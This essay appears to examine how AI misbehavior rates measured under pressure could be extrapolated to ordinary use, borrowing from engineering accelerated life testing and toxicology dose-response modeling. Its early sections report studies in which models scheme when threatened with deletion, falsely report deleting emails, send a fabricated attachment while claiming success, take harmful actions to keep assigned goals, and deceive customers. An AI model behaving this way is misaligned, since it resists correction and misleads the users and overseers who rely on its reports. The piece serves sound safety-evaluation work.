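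These rates were too low for useful comparisons, so the researchers added a passage from the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Comet, an AI web browser. The rate rose from 3% to 59%. With the passage included, removing the tool for editing files lowered the rate to 7%, but the rate was 63% with all the tools removed. Removing tools gives a model fewer ways to misbehave and fewer ways to do its work, but neither effect explains both results. Other models responded differently, and Grok 4 schemed less with tools than without them.

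In the same setup, factors that had small or inconsistent effects in the UK AISI study had large ones. Threatening the model with replacement instead of deletion of its weights lowered the rate from 59% to 3%, an odds ratio of about 47. Making the model's analysis one input among many, instead of the deciding one, lowered the rate to 7%, an odds ratio of about 19. These figures come from one model with one borrowed passage in one scenario, but they are enough to show that no single odds ratio for threats holds in every setting.

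Option scarcity is more common in ordinary work than threats to delete a model, because files go missing and services reach their limits. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on simulated everyday tasks such as shopping and email. The benchmark has 477 task variants with some form of pressure, each paired with a version without it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. In another task, an agent had to forward a label for returning a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while a second wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename, and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

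Deception was rare in the newest models from two developers. GPT-6 Astra had few deceptive runs, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs the AI judge could decide. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. An agent can finish a task before it meets the planned pressure, so comparing all pressured runs with their twins may understate the effect on agents that did meet it.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests a reason why broken tools lead to false reports. A failure often appears as only a short line of text, such as "file not found", and the model has no clear instruction on what to do next. Because it was trained to give complete and helpful answers, it tends to produce something that looks like a finished task. If this explanation is right, the misbehavior rate in ordinary use depends partly on how clearly the software signals an error, and a model may misreport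 its work without any threat or conflicting goal.

### How one model's rate varies between environments

Järviniemi and colleagues published sample counts that give misbehavior rates for each model in each environment. The table below pools closely related scenarios.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office email, alert scenario | 89% | 92% | 0% |
| Office email, two leak scenarios | 0.03% | 84% | 0% |
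| Filtering spam | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Sending an email about a chip purchase | 59% | 22% | 0% |
| Reviewing transcripts of AI tests | 0.5% | 63% | 0% |
| Sorting a chief executive's messages, three scenarios | 3% | 21% | 0% |
| Classifying security alerts | 0.3% | 8% | 0% |
| Compiling a review of security alerts | 30% | 17% | 30% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 3,180 of 3,590 runs of the alert scenario, but in only 1 of 2,944 runs of the two leak scenarios. All three are office-email tasks adapted from the Anthropic study, and the researchers varied the same factors in each. The odds of misbehavior were more than 20,000 times higher in the alert scenario. That figure is very rough because it depends on a single case in the leak scenarios, but even a cautious allowance for chance leaves a factor of about 4,000. By comparison, a typical goal conflict multiplied the odds by 1.5.

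Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved at almost the same rate as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the alert scenario, but it misbehaved in 84% of the leak runs. GPT-5 had no cases in 5,309 runs across ten environments but misbehaved in 30% of runs in the eleventh. Järviniemi and colleagues say some of those cases may reflect confusion about the task. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only in the other ten environments would have seen no misbehavior.

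Newer models show similar variation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured deception in eight kinds of customer service. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed near zero in most of them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro deceived customers in many. The kinds of service with the most deception also differed between models, so a setting that is risky for one model may not be risky for another.

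### What stays the same when the setting changes

Some patterns persist across settings. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, chose between taking a harmful action to preserve an assigned goal and refusing, which meant giving the goal up.

They first had the model compare goals in pairs and say which would be worse to lose, then compare harmful actions by severity. They used the answers to score each goal's importance and each action's severity. They then paired every goal with every action and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers, instead of counting sampled responses.

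The model was more likely to act harmfully when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the action was more severe. The two effects added up on the log-odds scale, as the UK AISI regression assumes for its factors. Their sum explained more than half of the variation in combinations that the researchers had kept out of the fit.

Placing the same choices inside a fictional story shifted the model toward refusal, but their ranking by risk stayed largely the same. Letting the model act through tools raised the rate of harmful actions, and making it discover the relevant facts itself lowered the rate. A short test could therefore help an evaluator find the riskiest situations, at least for this model, but its rates would be wrong for an agent at work.

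Jaipersaud and Creager also split the rate of harmful action into two parts:

harmful-action rate = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

In their simulated office environments, rates of harmful action were low mostly because the model often never reached the point of choosing whether to cause harm. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 2% of runs. It may always reach that choice and choose harm 2% of the time, or reach it in 10% of runs and choose harm in 20% of those. In the second case, a more capable model with the same preferences would act harmfully in 20% of runs if it always found the facts that lead to the choice.

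### One odds ratio, two baselines

Suppose that goal conflict has an odds ratio of exactly 1.5 in every setting. An evaluator applies it to a test scenario built to bring out misbehavior and to routine travel bookings:

| | Test scenario | Routine bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without goal conflict | 20% | 0.01% |
| Odds without goal conflict | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Odds multiplied by 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.00015 |
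| Rate with goal conflict | 27.3% | 0.015% |

The conflict raises the misbehavior rate by 7.3 percentage points in the test scenario. In a million routine bookings, it adds about 50 cases to the 100 that would have happened anyway.

In practice, the evaluator often knows only the 27.3% rate and wants to estimate the 0.01% rate. Dividing the odds by 1.5 gives 20%, the rate in the same test scenario without the conflict. The odds in routine bookings are lower by another factor of 2,500, which can't be calculated from the odds ratio. This factor comes from the difference between the two intercepts, so the evaluator has to measure the rate in routine bookings or find other evidence about it.

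A better estimate of the odds ratio would not help much. If the true value were 3 instead of 1.5, the rate in the test scenario without the conflict would be 11% instead of 20%. That correction is large for the test scenario but small next to the factor of 2,500.

An evaluator who does know the ordinary rate can use a stable odds ratio to forecast the rate under pressure. Someone who has measured 0.01% on routine bookings could forecast 0.015% for bookings in which the manager and the assistant have conflicting goals. But odds ratios are hardest to check where misbehavior is rare, because the check can take many runs. In Hopman and colleagues' data, reducing the threat divided the odds of misbehavior by about 47 when the prompt included the browser passage. If the same ratio held without the passage, the rate would fall from 3% to about 0.07%, or one case in 1,500 runs, and the researchers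 ran only 100 per condition.

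## How do engineers infer normal lifetimes from tests under stress?

Manufacturers also have to estimate failure rates that are too low to observe directly. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have only eight months to test components that should last 10 or 15 years. In normal conditions, few if any components would fail in that time. Engineers therefore use accelerated life testing. They run the components hotter, at a higher voltage or under a heavier load, record how long each one lasts, and calculate how long it would have lasted in normal use.

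Engineers apply stress to produce failures. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units tested. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail.

### The acceleration factor

Engineers multiply a part's lifetime under stress by the acceleration factor (AF) to get its lifetime in normal use. If the factor is 50, a part that fails after 100 hours in the test would last about 5,000 hours in normal use.

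The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median life falls to about 10 months, an acceleration factor of 14. For a language model, the equivalent is to run many ordinary tasks at once. This requires no extrapolation, but very rare misbehavior could still take millions of runs to appear.

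Raising the stress can give much larger factors, but only if it produces the same failures as normal use and just makes them happen sooner. NIST calls this true acceleration. Heat often has this effect in electronics, because many parts fail through slow chemical reactions or drifting atoms, and heat speeds up both. For such failures, engineers calculate the factor from a relationship between temperature and reaction speed that the chemist Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late 1800s:

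AF = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

- exp[x] is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- T_use and T_stress are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).
- Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy it takes to start the reaction. The higher it is, the more the reaction speeds up with heat.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy.

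Suppose engineers test a part at 125°C (398.15 K) for use at 55°C (328.15 K). The difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is about 0.000536, and dividing it by k gives 6.22. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives a factor of 77 for the same temperatures and activation energy.

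| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time in use equal to 1,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |

An error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy therefore changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of almost two. The same error has a larger effect when the test and use temperatures are further apart. In NIST's example of a part tested at 125°C and used at 25°C, the predicted lifetime in use is 133 times the lifetime in the test if the activation energy is 0.5 eV, and 17,597 times if it is 1.0 eV. Engineers reduce this uncertainty by testing at several temperatures or by relying on earlier tests of the same kind of failure.

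For voltage, pressure and similar loads, they often use the inverse power law:

AF = (V_stress/V_use)ⁿ

V_stress and V_use are the loads in the test and in normal use, and n describes how strongly the load shortens the part's life. Escobar and Meeker apply this to generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimeter. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimeter, and the results gave an estimate of 9 for n. Testing at 170 instead of 120 would then shorten the insulation's life by a factor of about 23. The factor would be 11 if n were 7, and 46 if n were 11. None of the 15 samples at 170 failed in the 6,480 hours of the test, so all the failures used to estimate n occurred at higher voltages, further from normal use.

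### Raising the stress on the same unit

In a step-stress test, engineers raise the stress on each unit in steps until it fails or the test ends. This produces failures quickly, but a unit that fails at the fourth step also carries damage from the first three.

Nelson's *Accelerated Life Testing* (1980) showed how to use such data to estimate how long units would last at a constant stress. His cumulative exposure model assumes that a surviving unit's remaining life depends only on its current stress and the total damage so far.

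Suppose a batch of parts runs for 100 hours at low stress and then moves to a high stress at which the parts age five times as fast. At the moment of the change, they have the same damage as parts that have spent 20 hours at high stress. If one fails 30 hours later, engineers treat it as having lasted 50 hours at high stress, although it ran for 130 hours in all. After the change, the share of parts that have failed by time t is

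F(t) = F₂(t − t₁ + s), where F₂(s) = F₁(t₁)

F₁ and F₂ are the shares that would fail by a given time at constant low and constant high stress, respectively. The stress rises from low to high at time t₁, and s is the time at high stress that does as much damage as t₁ at low stress. In the example, t₁ is 100 hours and s is 20 hours. Fitting both curves to the data separates the effect of the current stress from the effect of earlier damage.

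One of Nelson's data sets comes from testing cable insulation under six patterns of rising voltage to estimate its life at a constant 400 volts per thousandth of an inch. *Cumulative Damage Model for Step Stress Profiles*, from the software company ReliaSoft, reproduces the data. ReliaSoft cautions in *Time-Varying Stress Models* that tests with changing stress give less certain results than constant-stress tests of the same length and sample size.

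PropensityBench raises pressure in a similar way, adding each new message to the earlier ones in the model's context (the text it can read when it responds). But Nelson's assumption is much less plausible for a conversation than for a cable. Damage to insulation only accumulates, whereas a model that has already refused several times may become more likely to refuse again. The order of the messages could also matter, since an urgent deadline may have more effect after a calm message than after ten urgent ones.

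Testers can check this directly because they can copy a model and its conversation exactly, whereas engineers can't undo the wear on a cable. They could send the same high-pressure message to one copy that has received seven milder messages and to another that has received seven neutral ones. If the first copy misbehaves in 12% of runs and the second in 5%, the earlier pressure accounts for the difference. They could also reorder the seven milder messages, which should leave the misbehavior rate unchanged if only the total pressure matters.

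### Failures that happen only under stress

An acceleration factor is meaningful only if the test causes the same kind of failure as normal use. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, warns in a guide to analyzing such tests that whether the final estimate is valid depends on this assumption.

Escobar and Meeker describe a case in which it broke down. Engineers tested an insulating material for high-performance electromagnets at five voltage levels, from 100.3 to 361.4 kilovolts per millimeter, to estimate how long it would last at about 50. At the four lower levels, the logarithm of the lifetime fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the voltage rose. The results at 361.4 did not fit that line, because a new kind of failure had appeared. Insulation engineers thought the likely cause was a build-up of heat that was unimportant at lower voltages. Meeker and Escobar left those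 results out when they reanalyzed the data.

Including them would have made the predicted lifetime too long. An additional way to fail can only shorten lives at the highest voltage, which makes the line steeper and raises it at the lower voltages of normal use. Engineers studying light-emitting diodes had the same problem. They kept the bad data at first and got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

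The same thing could happen with language models, and some evidence suggests that their reasons for misbehaving change with pressure. In the earlier example with pressure levels from 0 (ordinary) to 4, each step down divides the odds by 4.75, so a rate of 20% at level 4 becomes 1.1% at level 2 and about 0.05% at level 0. Now suppose a second cause of misbehavior that acts only at level 4 raises the rate there to 40%. Extending a line through the measurements at levels 2 and 4 down to level 0 would give an ordinary rate of about 0.02%, which is too low. An evaluator who measured only level 4 and used the multiplier of 4.75 from another study would get 0.13%, which is too high.

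Even when every kind of failure in the test also occurs in normal use, stress can change the share of failures that each kind accounts for. NIST therefore advises engineers to analyze each kind separately, with its own acceleration factor. Suppose that at 125°C, 95% of failures have an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the other 5% have one of 0.3 eV. At 55°C, the first kind becomes about 78 times rarer, but the second becomes only 6.5 times rarer and so makes up 39% of failures. If engineers applied the factor of 78 to all failures, the true failure rate in use would be about 55% higher than their estimate.

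To do the same with misbehavior, evaluators would have to sort the cases by cause before fitting any curve. Engineers can often find the cause by examining the broken part. Evaluators can read transcripts, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but a model's written reasoning may be incomplete, so some cases will be hard to classify.

High stress can also hide a failure. Electronic Design's *Wrong Method* reports that a stack of pneumatic valves failed under random vibration between −20°C and −30°C but worked well at any higher or lower temperature.

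Because of these problems, engineers use one kind of test to find weaknesses and another to estimate lifetimes. To find weaknesses, they combine severe stresses such as vibration and rapid temperature changes, study each failure, and change the design if the same failure could happen in use. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to predict normal performance from such tests. The tests can mislead engineers even about what to fix. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Nelson's 1990 textbook in which a company made a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred in use.

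Red teaming resembles these searches for weaknesses. It can reveal something worth fixing, but it gives no acceleration factor for ordinary office work.

### Why good plans put more units at low stress

In a 2013 paper on the pitfalls of accelerated testing, Meeker and his co-authors list testing the same number of units at every stress level as a mistake. It may also seem natural to concentrate on high stress, where failures come quickly.

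A test of an electronic device that Escobar and Meeker describe shows a better plan. The device normally operates at 10°C:

| Temperature | Units on test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 30 | 0 |
| 40°C | 100 | 10 |
| 60°C | 20 | 9 |
| 80°C | 15 | 14 |

The engineers tested most of the units at 40°C. About as many failed there as at 60°C, where they tested only a fifth as many units. The 30 units at the normal temperature were unlikely to fail, but several early failures among them would have revealed a serious error in the extrapolation.

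Low-stress results need this extra precision because they have more influence on the estimate. In the example with rates of 1.1% at level 2 and 20% at level 4, a straight line on the log-odds scale gives

log odds at level 0 = 2 × (log odds at level 2) − (log odds at level 4)

Any error at level 2 counts double. Misbehavior is also rarer there, so each run gives less information. With n runs and a misbehavior rate of p, the variance of the estimated log odds is about 1/[np(1 − p)]. The variance of the estimate at level 0 is therefore about

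4/[n₂p₂(1 − p₂)] + 1/[n₄p₄(1 − p₄)]

The subscripts refer to levels 2 and 4. For a total of 1,000 runs, the variance is smallest with about 880 at level 2 and 120 at level 4:

| Runs at level 2 | Runs at level 4 | Expected cases at level 2 | 95% margin on the estimated odds at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 120 | 9.6 | a factor of 3.8 either way |
| 500 | 500 | 5.5 | a factor of 5.5 either way |
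| 120 | 880 | 1.3 | a factor of about 30 either way |

The plan in the last row also has a 27% chance of finding no misbehavior at level 2, which would make it impossible to draw a line.

Testing at even lower pressure can produce too few cases for a reliable estimate. At level 1, the misbehavior rate would be about 0.23%, so 1,000 runs would produce only about two cases. For estimating lifetimes, NIST suggests at least 10 failures and warns that estimates from fewer than five are often very inaccurate. Evaluators could similarly choose the mildest conditions that still produce enough cases to measure.

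These margins cover only random variation and assume that the line is straight. A straight line fits any two points, so evaluators should move some runs to level 3 to check for a bend. Even that would reveal only a large bend. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually show only the most serious errors in an acceleration model and typically contain no useful evidence of errors near normal use.

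### What carries over to language models

Evaluators can adopt these test plans almost unchanged, but not the acceleration factor, which converts a part's time to failure under stress into its time to failure in normal use. That conversion makes sense because the part would eventually fail in normal use too, but a model that finishes a task honestly isn't on its way to misbehaving. Pressure changes how likely a run is to end in misbehavior, so the closest equivalent is an odds ratio.

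Engineers have methods for yes-or-no results. Escobar and Meeker list tests that record only whether each unit failed, and they cite a 1977 paper by Meeker and Hahn on using such tests to estimate survival where failures are rare. Suppose evaluators knew that a certain kind of pressure multiplied the odds of misbehavior by 78. If a model then completed 1,000 runs under pressure without misbehaving, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% for its rate under pressure, and so about 0.004% for its ordinary rate. Establishing that second limit from ordinary runs alone would take 78,000 of them without misbehavior.

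This would be a large saving, but it depends entirely on the figure of 78. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) examines a similar shortcut, in which people test a few units at one very high stress, see almost no failures, and claim to have demonstrated reliability in normal use. To justify that claim, they would need to know how the probability of failure changes with stress, which they can't learn from a single test at high stress.

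Engineers also usually test similar parts that fail in one fairly simple way, and the 2013 pitfalls paper warns against accelerated life tests of whole systems. Two copies of a language model are more alike than any two factory parts, but their tasks vary widely, and the same model can misbehave often in one office-email scenario and almost never in another. Evaluators can get closer to the engineering method by treating each scenario as a separate component. They would vary the pressure within each scenario, fit a separate curve to its results, and then combine the estimated ordinary rates, weighted by how often each kind of task comes up in real use.

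They should also expect the spread in misbehavior rates across scenarios to change with the level of pressure. In metal fatigue tests, lifetimes typically vary more at low stress than at high stress, and Escobar and Meeker note that assuming a constant spread can make predictions for low stress too optimistic. Likewise, scenarios with similar misbehavior rates under strong pressure may have very different rates under mild pressure.

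The lack of a measured pressure scale is harder to overcome. Engineers know the exact distance between 55°C and 125°C in the Arrhenius equation, but evaluators often know only that one message exerts more pressure than another. In the example with levels 0 to 4, the estimate of 0.05% depends on level 0 being as far below level 2 as level 2 is below level 4. If the gap between levels 0 and 2 is actually half as large, the ordinary rate is about 0.23%. If it is twice as large, the rate is about 0.002%. The same measurements at levels 2 and 4 can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about 100.

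Using numbers in the messages would only partly solve this. A tester can cut a deadline from 96 hours to 48 and then to 24, but has no reason to assume that each halving has the same effect on a model.

Engineers have to choose a scale even for a stress they can measure physically. Escobar and Meeker discuss a test of metal springs in which engineers measured how far they compressed each spring. Under the conditions of interest, the estimated point by which 10% of the springs fail is about 900 million cycles if the analysis uses the logarithm of that distance, but about 84 million if it uses the distance itself. The data favored the logarithm but could not rule out the other choice. The engineers' experience with similar materials also supported the logarithm, although they could still design for the lower figure to be safe. Evaluators can run a similar sensitivity analysis by repeating the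 extrapolation with several plausible spacings and reporting the full range of results.

Engineers can also justify their curves with physics. The Arrhenius equation began as an empirical rule, and later theory explained why it works. Escobar and Meeker quote Nelson's view that in some applications, such as motor insulation, engineers should doubt data that don't fit the equation. No theory of language models predicts how the odds of misbehavior change with pressure, so evaluators have no comparable reason to trust a curve over the measurements.

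A long record of successful predictions can partly make up for a missing theory. Engineers use the inverse power law, which has no firm basis in physics, because it has often described their data well. How far they can extrapolate also depends on experience. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability engineer Ralph Evans, who thought acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but said much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". NIST, however, describes factors of several hundred to several thousand for one way that microchips wear out, which engineers had established through earlier tests.

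Going from 20% at level 4 to 0.05% at level 0 means dividing the odds by about 500. To justify such a large extrapolation, evaluators would need to make similar predictions for many models and tasks and compare them with measured rates. Applying a common multiplier to the PropensityBench scores was a small test of this kind, and a few of the forecasts were far off.

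## How does toxicology estimate risk at low doses, and why do good fits disagree?

Toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things, also measure at high levels and predict at low ones. A water regulator may want to know whether traces of a chemical cause one extra cancer among 100,000 people. A few hundred mice on that dose would almost certainly show no effect, so toxicologists give the animals far larger doses, count the tumors and fit a curve. They often have to extend the curve many orders of magnitude below the observable data, according to a report for the UK's Food Standards Agency.

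Whether a mouse develops a tumor is a yes-or-no outcome, and so is whether a run ends in misbehavior. Toxicology's dose-response curve is therefore closer to a misbehavior response curve than an engineer's acceleration factor is.

### Four common curves

EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists the formulas that toxicologists use most. Here d is the dose, F(d) is the probability that this dose causes the harm, and a, b and k are numbers chosen to fit the data:

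- Logit: F(d) = 1/(1 + exp[−(a + b ln d)])
- Probit: F(d) = Φ(a + b ln d)
- Weibull: F(d) = 1 − exp(−b dᵏ)
- Multistage: F(d) = 1 − exp[−(b₁d + b₂d² + … + bₖdᵏ)]

The logit curve assumes that the log odds of harm rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the dose. The probit curve assumes that each animal has its own tolerance and that the logarithms of those tolerances follow a bell curve. Φ(x) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle. Engineers also use the Weibull curve to model lifetimes. The multistage curve comes from the idea that a cell turns cancerous only after several separate changes, each of which the chemical may make more likely.

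Near zero dose, the multistage curve is almost a straight line if b₁ is above zero, while the other three curves, in these forms, generally are not. EPA prefers models that reflect the biology but says that without such a model, dose-response modeling is largely curve fitting.

### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose half the animals develop tumors at dose 10 and 10% do at dose 5, and toxicologists want to estimate the risk at dose 1. Dose 5 is one halving below dose 10, and dose 1 is about 3.32 halvings below it, because 2^3.32 is about 10. Each dose-response curve has a different rule for how risk changes when the dose is halved.

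On the logit curve, halving the dose cuts the odds from 1 to 1/9, so each halving divides them by 9. After 3.32 halvings, the odds are 1/9^3.32, or about 1/1,480, which is a risk of 0.07%.

On the Weibull curve, −ln(1 − F) shrinks by a constant factor each time the dose is halved. It is 0.693 at dose 10 and 0.105 at dose 5, so the factor is 6.58. Dose 1 is 3.32 halvings below dose 10, so its value is 0.693/6.58^3.32, or 0.0013, which is a risk of 0.13%.

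On the probit curve, each halving of the dose moves the risk down a bell curve by a fixed number of standard deviations. Here one halving takes the risk from 50%, the middle of the curve, to 10%, which is 1.28 standard deviations below it. Dose 1 is 3.32 halvings below the 50% dose, so it is 3.32 × 1.28 = 4.26 standard deviations below the middle. The estimated risk is the share of the curve below that point, about 0.001%.

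| Dose | Probit | Logit | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 25.5% | 24.4% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.60% | 0.87% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.07% | 0.13% |

At dose 1, the Weibull risk is nearly 130 times the probit risk. The data at doses 5 and 10 can't show which is right, because all three curves fit them perfectly. Testing another 50 animals at dose 7 would hardly help, because the three predictions there are within 2.4 percentage points of each other and the standard error would be about 6 points. To rule out the Weibull curve by testing at dose 1, toxicologists would need about 2,300 animals with no tumors.

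A multistage curve widens the gap. With b₁ = 0.0050, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 0.00064, it also gives 50% at dose 10 and 10% at dose 5, but 0.56% at dose 1. The linear term b₁d contributes less than a tenth of the exponent at dose 10 and almost nine tenths of it at dose 1. High-dose data therefore barely constrain the term that matters most at low doses.

The curves disagree less about the dose that produces a given risk than about the risk at a given dose. The dose that causes tumors in one animal in 100,000 is about 0.17 on the Weibull curve, 0.26 on the logit curve and 1.0 on the probit curve, a sixfold range. Regulators often need that dose because they can limit what a factory emits. An evaluator of language models needs the misbehavior rate under a given mild condition, which corresponds to the risk at a given dose and so varies more between curves.

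### Harm that happens without the chemical

Some animals develop tumors without any of the chemical. If c is the share that do, and the chemical causes its tumors by an entirely separate route, the total risk is

P(d) = c + (1 − c)F(d)

Abbott's formula includes the factor (1 − c) because the chemical can only add a case among animals that would not have had a tumor anyway. Under this formula, the background has almost no effect on the extra risk from a small dose, and a probit curve still predicts almost no extra risk.

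The prediction changes if the chemical speeds up a process that is already causing tumors. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment*, treated the existing causes as a dose D₀ that every animal receives anyway. If H is the curve for the shared process and β is the strength of the new chemical, the incidence of cancer from that process is

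H(D₀ + βd) ≈ H(D₀) + βH′(D₀)d

H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at the background dose. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so for small d the extra risk is proportional to d as long as that slope is above zero. No animal's total dose is below D₀, so none is on the flat bottom of the curve, where the probit and Weibull predictions diverge.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose untreated animals develop tumors at a rate of 0.1%. A probit curve on which the background counts as a dose of 10 already received, Φ(4.455 × ln[(10 + d)/20]), gives 0.1% at dose 0, 10% at dose 5 and 50% at dose 10. A probit curve with an independent background can match all three figures too:

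| Dose | Extra risk, independent background | Extra risk, additive background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 points | 0.29 points |
| 0.1 | effectively none | 0.016 points |
| 0.01 | effectively none | 0.0015 points |

The two curves match for every group in the experiment, including the untreated one, but differ by a factor of almost 300 at dose 1. Below dose 0.1, the additive risk falls about tenfold for each tenfold drop in dose.

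Crump and colleagues also calculated how straight the line is for models in which a cell needs a certain number of hits to become cancerous. The true incidence is at most 1.18 times what the initial slope predicts at a dose that doubles the background incidence, and at most 1.004 times at a dose that raises it by 10%.

A line drawn down from a high experimental dose is less accurate. If that dose raises the incidence to (1 + p) times the background, the line can overstate the extra risk at low doses by a factor of up to p/ln(1 + p). This factor is 1.4 for a dose that doubles the background and about 21 for one that multiplies it by 100. Crump and colleagues conclude that a straight line gives a poor estimate only when the background rate is extremely small.

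### What 24,000 mice showed

In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to replace some of this theory with data. It fed mice 2-acetylaminofluorene, a chemical that causes cancer in rodents, for up to 33 months. The experiment used more than 24,000 mice and became known as the "megamouse" study. Its official name, ED01, refers to the effective dose that causes tumors in 1% of animals, a dose that ordinary studies are too small to find.

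The rate of liver tumors rose roughly in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold (a dose below which the chemical has no effect), while the rate of bladder tumors stayed close to the untreated rate at lower doses and then climbed steeply. In *Dose and time response models for the incidence of bladder and liver neoplasms*, Farmer, Kodell and colleagues (1980) fitted separate probit curves to each type of tumor at each stage of the experiment.

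The argument continued despite the large number of mice. Some statisticians later reanalyzed the results and claimed that bladder tumors had a threshold dose. A task force of toxicologists rejected linear extrapolation and suspected that small doses might even protect the bladder. Researchers defending the center's analysis replied that the task force's model predicted too many bladder tumors in untreated mice, which would make a low dose look protective. The dispute depended on the background rate, which also determines the shape of the curve in Crump and colleagues' theory.

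A dose-response curve depends on the harm being measured as well as the chemical, because the same mice eating the same chemical can produce different curves for different harms. Evaluators of language models should likewise fit separate curves to false reports and deleted messages, even when both come from the same runs.

The study used several hundred times as many animals as a typical dose group, but it measured risks directly only down to about 1%. Regulators care about risks at least a thousand times smaller.

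### How regulators avoid choosing a curve

Regulators now mostly use curves where the data are. They choose a response near the low end of what an experiment can detect and estimate the dose that produces it, called the benchmark dose. EPA asks researchers always to report the dose for 10% extra risk, since most cancer studies in animals can't detect much less. Extra risk is the increase as a share of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy:

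extra risk = [P(d) − P(0)]/[1 − P(0)]

In the three-curve example, the benchmark dose for 10% is 5 on every curve, by construction. For 5% it is 3.8 on the Weibull curve, 4.0 on the logit curve and 4.1 on the probit curve. The choice of curve changes the 5% benchmark dose by 7%, compared with a factor of 130 for the risk at dose 1.

To allow for chance, regulators usually start from the lower end of the benchmark dose's confidence interval, the range of doses that fit the data reasonably well. Their next step depends on how the chemical causes harm.

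If a chemical damages DNA directly, toxicologists typically draw a straight line from the lower limit on the dose that causes 10% extra risk down to zero dose and zero extra risk. Suppose that limit is a dose of 4. The line then gives an extra risk of 2.5% at dose 1 and one in 100,000 at dose 0.0004.

If the evidence suggests that small doses are harmless, toxicologists instead divide the starting dose by several safety factors, often 3 or 10 each. One factor may allow for differences between animals and people, and another for people who are unusually sensitive. Two factors of 10 would reduce a starting dose of 4 to 0.04. Toxicologists judge the remaining risk at that dose to be too small to matter, but they don't estimate it.

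In *Regulatory Cancer Risk Assessment Based on a Quick Estimate*, Gaylor and Gold point out that drawing a straight line from a 10% risk down to one in 100,000 gives the same "safe dose" as applying a safety factor of 10,000, because 10% divided by 0.001% is 10,000. The two methods still make different claims about that dose.

Earlier regulators had relied on curves further below the tested doses. One early method extended a probit line down to a "virtually safe dose" with a risk as low as one in 100 million. Its inventors considered it cautious, although the probit curve is the least cautious of the three in the example above. How cautious a curve is depends on its slope as well as its formula, and the early method used a shallow slope.

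### The dispute over the straight line

Under the linear no-threshold model, any dose carries some risk, and the risk is proportional to the dose. Radiation regulators adopted it when they had little choice. According to *An elementary theory leading to non-linear dose-risk relationships for radiation carcinogenesis* (Wright and Peto, 1969), people at the time received about 1 rad a year over long periods, while the data on cancer came from doses of about 100 rads or more. The international commission on radiation protection knew that a straight line might overestimate the risk but thought it unlikely to underestimate it.

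There are reasons besides caution to assume that risk is proportional to dose at low doses. A single damaged stretch of DNA can in principle start a cancer, so no dose is too small to matter. The argument from additive background also applies widely, since most cancers occur without exposure to the chemical being studied. And even if every person has a threshold, the population may not. Crump and colleagues note that when thresholds vary between people, a small extra dose will push some people over theirs, and the number of those people can rise in proportion to the dose.

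Critics reply that the body repairs damage and corrects small disturbances. Many chemicals that cause cancer don't damage DNA, and some of these make existing abnormal cells multiply. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* explains that toxicologists have traditionally assumed safe levels for these chemicals, and that they increasingly question the straight line even for chemicals that do damage DNA.

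Toxicologists disagree most sharply about harms other than cancer. Rhomberg (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, objected to a proposal to extend the straight-line default to these harms, saying it would overturn a basic principle of toxicology. Crump (2016), in *Bogen's Critique of Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions*, responded to another critic of the same kind of default.

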